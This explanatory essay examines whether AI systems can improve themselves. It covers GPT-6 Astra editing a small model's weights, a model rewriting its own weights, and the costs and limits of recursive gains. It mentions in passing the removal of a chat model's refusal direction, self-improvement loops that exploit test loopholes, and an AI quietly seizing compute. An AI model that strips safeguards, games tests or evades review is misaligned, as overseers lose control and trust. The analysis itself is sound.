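If three voters are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, and eleven such voters would reach 92%. Three voters that always give the same answer stay at 70%. Real copies of a language model fall somewhere in between, because they share all their weights but pick their words partly at random. If three copies gave a single shared answer half the time and voted independently otherwise, they would reach 74.2%.

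Voting among copies of a network does not help if the network lacks the method that the question requires. If three copies can only guess, and each is right half the time, their majority is also right half the time. If a misleading rule of thumb makes each copy right only 30% of the time, and their votes are independent, the majority is right only 21.6% of the time. Similarly, running a thousand copies of a model that retains nothing between conversations does not give it memory.

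A larger network can represent more methods, and it may learn new ones through training. Until then, the added units do nothing. If their outgoing weights start at zero, the enlarged network gives exactly the same answers as before. A larger model might also handle longer conversations, but if its weights stop changing when training ends, it will still forget them.

A new part can do something the old network couldn't do at any size. For lasting memory, the new part might be a store that the network writes to during one conversation and reads from in the next. Somebody or something has to design that part, train it and get the old network to use it.

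### How GPT-6 Astra repaired a smaller model

Rewriting existing weights has produced the most striking recent results. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT published a blog post describing how GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. The small model was known to keep repeating pieces of its own reasoning, often without ever reaching an answer.

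Astra could read and change the weights through Python, but it did not use gradients or retrain the model. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems, traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
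| GSM8K, word problems from school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

A direction here is a fixed combination of the numbers that make up a network's internal state. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $W$ is the table of weights through which a layer writes its output, an editor can weaken that direction by a share $\alpha$:

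$$W\;\leftarrow\;W-\alpha\,u\,u^{\top}W$$

Suppose a layer would have output $(3,4)$ and the direction is $(0,1)$. Weakening the output by 5% along that direction changes only the second component, giving $(3,3.8)$.

The edit probably didn't give the small model any new mathematical ability. The share of answers that stayed within the limit rose by 60 points and the share of right answers by 40, as one would expect if the model could already solve many of the problems when it finished. The MIT team also tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, and got no significant improvement. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

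Hindustan Times reports that Astra also wrote the weights of a network that could play Go. That is closer to adding a new network, because Astra produced a working one without training it. But these were simple examples, and the language models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, said Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Andy Arditi and colleagues had done similar work in 2024, when they found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse a request, and removed it. If Barez is right, Astra skilfully applied a human method to a new case.

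### A model that edited itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by letting a model edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace that blocked all training. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its edited and unedited weights on the same problems.

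With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the model's answers were cut off, but 96% of the ones it finished were correct. The model concluded that it was failing to stop, and compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. Its first edits, in late layers, worsened its performance. It then used 40 answers to estimate the direction of the difference at layer 8, and weakened that direction by 5%. On 490 new problems, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

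In later sessions, the researchers' software tested each edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three, which gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, reports that the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant and that the newsroom found no independent replication.

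Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions, each starting from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the gains did not accumulate. They stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the sessions, but three unrelated edits would appear in order of increasing accuracy one time in six by chance. They did not have an edited model run the next session on itself, and leave that to future work.

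They also tested whether the model could repair damage. They overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in a copy of the model, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero, and told the original model only that some values were corrupt. The model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in the damaged table, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other tables. Accuracy recovered to 33%. Capping only the damaged table would have brought it to 55%, so the other 19 caps reduced the recovery. The model had tested the repair only on written problems, but it also restored most of the copy's ability with images.

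Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models broke themselves by adding random noise. Fan and colleagues think greater size added the ability to experiment, since only the largest model used its test results to decide what to do next.

These results show an early form of self-modification, but the rules only allowed the model to replace tables of weights with others of the same size, so it couldn't have added a memory.

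### Nine steps to a lasting memory

To add one without human help, a system would have to:

1. Detect the gap, by noticing that users keep explaining things they explained last week.
2. State an objective, such as answering questions about earlier conversations without the transcript.
3. Obtain data, including conversations with the same people over weeks or months.
4. Propose a network that can store what matters and find it again.
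5. Test whether it works for new people and new subjects.
6. Connect it, so that the main network writes to it and uses what comes back.
7. Preserve old skills while doing so.
8. Pay for the experiments, including the failures.
9. Repeat, with the improved system looking for the next gap.

AI systems can already do parts of most of these steps, but nobody has shown a system doing all nine for a capability as general as lasting memory.

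### Finding the gap and defining success

Fan and colleagues' model had help with the first step. Before each session, their software reported how accurate the model was, how many answers ran out of tokens, and how many ended in repetition. A lack of memory is harder to spot because each conversation can look good by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares several. A language model could probably do that if given the transcripts and asked what was wrong. But people identified this gap long ago, so finding it again would be little evidence that machines can find gaps that people have missed.

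The objective is easier to define for some parts of memory than for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* recounts AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that the more easily a program can verify a task's result, the easier the task is to automate. A program can check whether a system remembers a user's nut allergy, but checking whether it understands the user's business better after a month is much harder.

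A robot can work out part of its own objective. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) first train a robot's network to imitate demonstrations and predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The robot then practises, using its own predictions to calculate its reward and recognise success. If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 35 after a movement, the movement probably helped. People still choose the tasks and supply the demonstrations, but they don't have to write a separate scoring program for each task. A similar predictor for memory would have to learn from examples of successful remembering.

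The model itself is one possible source of those examples. SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model write its own training data and then train on it. This can turn a document into a form that is easier to learn from. But *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out that a model that improves without outside feedback can't create information it doesn't already have. It can still get better, because models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, and training can make the answers they judge to be good more likely. That might help a model use its memory more carefully, but the model could never learn from such training what a particular user said last week.

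### Adapters, experts and generated weights

For the fourth step, researchers already have several ways to add to a network without training it again from the beginning.

The most common is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train while the original weights stay frozen. In the method called LoRA, the adapter for a table $W$ is the product of two thin tables:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain 320,000 weights, or 1.3% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as it did before. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes a rank-32 adapter that specialises a 27-billion-parameter model for coding agents and tool use. Such an adapter can change what a network does, but it adds no operation that the frozen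 design lacked, because $W'$ is still a table of the same size in the same place.

A larger module can do that. In 2022, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind gave a frozen language model sight by adding layers that read the output of a frozen image network. Each new layer computes something, $m$, from the image and adds it to the language model's internal state, $h$, through an adjustable gate $g$:

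$$h'=h+\tanh(g)\,m$$

The gate starts at zero, and $\tanh(0)=0$, so the language model at first ignores the images. Training then opens the gate as far as the images help. The combined system, Flamingo, could answer questions about pictures, which the language model alone could not. Flamingo is a good precedent for adding a memory, but people noticed the missing ability, designed the layers and collected the images and text.

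In a mixture of experts, a small router chooses a few of the network's many alternative blocks, called experts, to process each token. This reduces the computation a large network needs. One of the models Raschka lists has 250 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion, or 6%, for any one token. The experts usually train together, and nobody assigns them jobs. An expert added later to provide a new function may never be trained, because it learns only when the router chooses it, and the router is unlikely to choose an untrained expert. Designers can force the router to use the new expert, but it has the same internal design as the others, so adding it would not create a store that lasts between conversations.

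It is also possible to have one network write the weights of another. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, use addition with a chosen prime modulus as a test. A generator $H$ receives the prime $p$ and produces the weights $\theta$ of a second network, which should then do the sum:

$$\theta=H(p),\qquad M_\theta(a,b)\approx(a+b)\bmod p$$

Training passes the second network's errors back to the generator. The transformer that turned numbers into angles had to learn its one modulus, 113, from thousands of sums, whereas this generator is meant to produce a suitable network for any prime. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to everyday programming jobs that are hard to reduce to rules, such as picking out the important lines in a log. One network writes a small adapter that enables another network to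 do the job.

Generating a complete network is harder because the hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings of its weights, so a generator has difficulty learning what good networks have in common. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta and Biggs, 2026) therefore trains its generator on networks whose units have been put into matching order. The generator produces complete weights for several standard types of network, including image networks and the language model BERT.

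*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a growing field that treats weights as data in this way. The field's methods do not yet work on models as large as the leading ones. In *Neural network weights as a generative resource to build new models*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that good networks cluster in particular regions of the space of possible weights, which makes them easier to generate, but acknowledge that unrestricted generation at the largest scale is not yet possible. A more basic limit for lasting memory is that a generator trained on existing networks learns what those networks look like, so it is most likely to produce more of the same kind.

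Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993, which he described as a thought experiment, needs no separate generator. Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022) reports on a practical version from his group. One table of weights produces the patterns and the learning rate for its own next update, which applies the same correction that DeltaNet uses to replace an old entry in its memory. It outperformed an LSTM and a version that could not modify itself, both at learning from a few examples and at playing several games. So networks can usefully learn to change themselves while they run, but people designed the form of the update, and training only taught the network how to use it.

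### Testing, connecting and keeping old skills

Fan and colleagues' sessions show what a careful test involves. The edited and unedited models answered the same problems with the same random choices, so only problems that one got right and the other got wrong counted in the comparison. In the last test of the layer-8 edit, 14 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If the edit made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, a result at least that favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time. But the model had already tried many edits, and this was one of three tests of the same edit, so the evaluation on 490 new problems was still necessary.

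Testing lasting memory this way takes much longer than testing mathematics. Researchers can shorten the test by replaying old conversations quickly, but the replay is not fully realistic, because the questions people ask next week depend partly on how well the system remembered things this week.

A good memory store is also useless if the main network doesn't draw on it, much as CLIP didn't use the colour information it had. The memory would have to return its contents in a form that the other layers can process, and those layers would have to learn when to rely on it. Flamingo's gates solve part of this, because training adjusts how much each new layer contributes. Training a connection to memory would require many situations where remembering something leads to a better answer.

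Freezing the original weights makes an addition easy to undo, but old skills may still suffer while the addition is switched on, because a new module can disturb the internal state that every later layer depends on. In the damage experiment, damaging eight rows of numbers in one of 64 layers was enough to stop a 27-billion-parameter model from solving anything. When the original weights do change, researchers can mix old training data with the new, or penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Both methods protect only the skills that researchers thought to include. Fan and colleagues measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so their results can't rule out that the best edit made it worse at other tasks, such as translating poetry.

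### Learning after deployment in late 2026

In November 2026, according to Fan and colleagues, a language model is still normally "trained once, frozen and deployed".

Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* separates three claims that discussions often treat as one. Continual learning means a system improves with experience. Bounded self-improvement means the system also helps turn that experience into a lasting change that has passed tests. Recursive self-improvement means the system improves the process that produces such changes. A system can do any of these without the others.

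In these terms, a model that saves notes between conversations has a simple form of continual learning. Sakana AI's method for turning documents into weight changes goes further because it stores the lesson in the network itself. Fan and colleagues' model is a case of bounded self-improvement because its edits had to pass a test and are lasting. However, it learned nothing from users and did not get better at editing from one session to the next.

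There are practical reasons to keep weights frozen even where the technique exists. Millions of people use the same weights, so a lesson from one person's conversation could affect everyone else's answers. Giving each user a separate adapter would avoid that, and an adapter with 100 million weights takes up only about 200 megabytes. Testing the adapters would be a much bigger problem than storing them. Fan and colleagues' best sessions each ran for a few hours on one graphics processor. If each session took three hours, a single round of edits for a million users would take about 340 years of processor time.

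A company's safety check applies only to the weights it tested, so it doesn't cover a model whose weights have since been edited. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every model that another model makes, after testing for safety as well as performance. That would be sensible, but it would put a person back into every round of self-improvement.

### What a round costs

Editing a small model takes few resources by the standards of AI research, but Astra's successful session still took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. A new memory design would probably have to be trained at several sizes, because the advantages of new designs often shrink or disappear in larger networks.

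*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a GPT-4-era essay on the blog amistrongeryet, uses the example of a manufacturer to explain why an improvement can work and still fail to pay for the next one. The company spends \$10 million a year making widgets. It spends \$5 million on research and gets a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves \$300,000 a year. At that rate, it takes more than 16 years to recover the cost of the research.

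The same calculation gives a very different result for a large AI company. If it spends \$1 billion a year on computing, a 3% saving is worth \$30 million a year, and research costing \$5 million pays for itself in two months. So the loop can make financial sense for a few companies well before it does for anyone else. But it continues only if the company keeps finding improvements that are worth their cost.

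Cheap AI researchers would lower only part of the cost of training a model. The essay cites an old estimate that staff accounted for 18% of that cost for a leading model, and hardware for most of the rest. The main attraction of AI researchers, though, is that there could be many more of them. A hundred times as many researchers would have far more ideas, but they would share the same processors for testing them, so most ideas would wait in a queue or get a very small test.

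### When gains repeat

The last step is to do it all again. Suppose the first round of self-improvement brings a gain $g$ on some index of ability, and each later round yields $r$ times as much as the one before. The total is

$$g+gr+gr^2+gr^3+\dots=\frac{g}{1-r}\qquad\text{if } r<1$$

Suppose each round's gain is $r$ times the previous one. With a first gain of 10 points and $r=0.5$, the later rounds add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

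| $r$ | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

The first few rounds don't reliably show whether a process is approaching a limit, as with $r = 0.9$, or accelerating, as with $r = 1.1$. After five rounds, the totals are 41 and 61, a difference that an unusually good or bad start could easily produce. Fan and colleagues' results can't be used to estimate $r$, because no session built on an earlier one. In practice, $r$ would also change from round to round, and might stay above 1 for some time before falling.

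The formula also leaves out time. If every round brings the same gain but takes longer than the last, progress has no ceiling but still doesn't explode. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* mentions Wright's law, a pattern from aircraft manufacturing in which each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by 20%. Each further 20% cut therefore required twice as much production as the last. If each round of AI research likewise cut the labour of research by 20%, work would go 1.25 times as fast, but the next round would require twice as much work and so take 1.6 times as long. If the first round took a year, the fifth would take six and a half years.

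### Why later rounds may bring less

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B illustrates how improvements get harder to find. Before the edit, 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit, so one change could fix many of them. Afterwards, 33.1% still did. The edited model got about 72 answers right for every 100 it finished. If a second edit ended all the remaining repetition, and the model did equally well on those problems, its score would rise by 24 points, 0.6 times the first edit's gain of 40. This is probably an overestimate, because the answers that still hit the limit are likely to be on harder problems. To improve the model further, the editor would then have to find a different fault.

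A new kind of discovery, such as a working lasting memory, might make many other improvements possible, which could raise $r$ well above 1 for a while. The transformer was probably such a discovery for human researchers. The speed of self-improvement therefore also depends on whether a system can find new methods, because one that can only repair and refine what it has will run out of easy gains sooner.

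Limited computing power also lowers $r$. If the number of processors stays the same, a more capable system needs to learn more from each experiment just to maintain the pace of progress as discoveries get harder. It may well do this by choosing better experiments or predicting large-scale results from small ones.

Noise in the tests takes a growing share as well. Suppose the real effects of candidate changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the real part of a measured gain is then

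$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}=\frac15$$

A change that appears to add 5 points really adds about 1. If real effects are half as large in later rounds and the test stays the same, only about 6% of a measured gain is real. A system could fix this by running the test more times, but halving the random error takes four times as many runs.

Repetition also makes loopholes in the test more harmful. The system would count a gain from a loophole as progress, build on it, and use the same test to choose the next change. Each round would then favour changes that suit the test, and the measured $r$ could stay high while the real $r$ fell to zero.

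### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects losses of this kind to prevent an explosion (*Lossy self-improvement*, Interconnects, March 2026). He accepts that models are already helping to improve models. But recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires a closed loop in which each model brings larger gains than the last and efficiency doesn't fall as the loop runs. He expects friction to break all of these assumptions, so that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

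His first reason is that agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while leading models have to do well on many at once. A lower prediction error, for example, does not always make a model more helpful to users. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must also preserve its old skills.

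Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because they are so similar that they tend to come up with the same solutions, much like the identical voters. Someone also has to direct them. Many researchers can use three or four agents, but few can find good work for 30 or 40 every day, and he doubts that many people could think of 300 tasks. Other agents could hand out the tasks, but Lambert thinks they will soon run into the same problem. He gives no evidence for this, and it is probably the weakest part of his case.

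Finally, companies have limited computing power and people who argue about how to use it. Lambert thinks this slows progress in general only slightly, but sees it as a serious objection to the idea that an AI system could quietly take over billions of dollars' worth of equipment for its own experiments.

He concludes that AI will make the industry very good at incremental progress in directions it can already see, but worries that it won't produce the paradigm shifts needed for things like continual learning. A reader replied that models can generate almost unlimited training data from mathematics, which would offset the growing complexity. That may be true for mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results, but it is less convincing for lasting memory.

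METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because a single rise in speed is consistent with both the start of an explosion and one large gain from AI assistance followed by smaller ones. Lambert himself predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

### Handing over the work by degrees

A preprint by researchers in China, posted in September 2026, proposes five levels of self-improvement on the way to what it calls "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the work at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system identifies more of its own weaknesses and decides how to deal with them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself. The scheme is useful for distinguishing the work people do from the work the system does, but a system can be at different levels for different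 steps. Fan and colleagues' model, for example, chose its own edits, while people chose the task and wrote the tests.

The article also describes a limited example of repetition. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds improving a 30-billion-parameter language model, using the results of each round to change its approach to the next. The improvement was modest, and four rounds would be too few to estimate $r$ even if the gains had been large.

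Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI systems generating better and better AI systems by themselves is "nonsense". He pointed out that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades, in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, without causing an intelligence explosion. In his view, a system would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

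Bentley's history is a good reason not to treat every self-improving program as the start of something larger. But his conditions are stricter than large gains require. Better algorithms have repeatedly let the same hardware do more, so a system that improved only its software could improve a lot before reaching the limits of its hardware. Real-world testing is harder to avoid, at least for capabilities like memory that depend on what people say and do over time. The preprint accepts part of the objection, noting that self-improvement becomes pointless if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth. It also predicts that people will keep checking that successive versions are better.

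Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, observed that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility. There may therefore never be an obvious last model built by humans. The same could happen with lasting memory. People might specify the objective, an agent might design the store, another network might generate some of its weights, and a person might approve the result.
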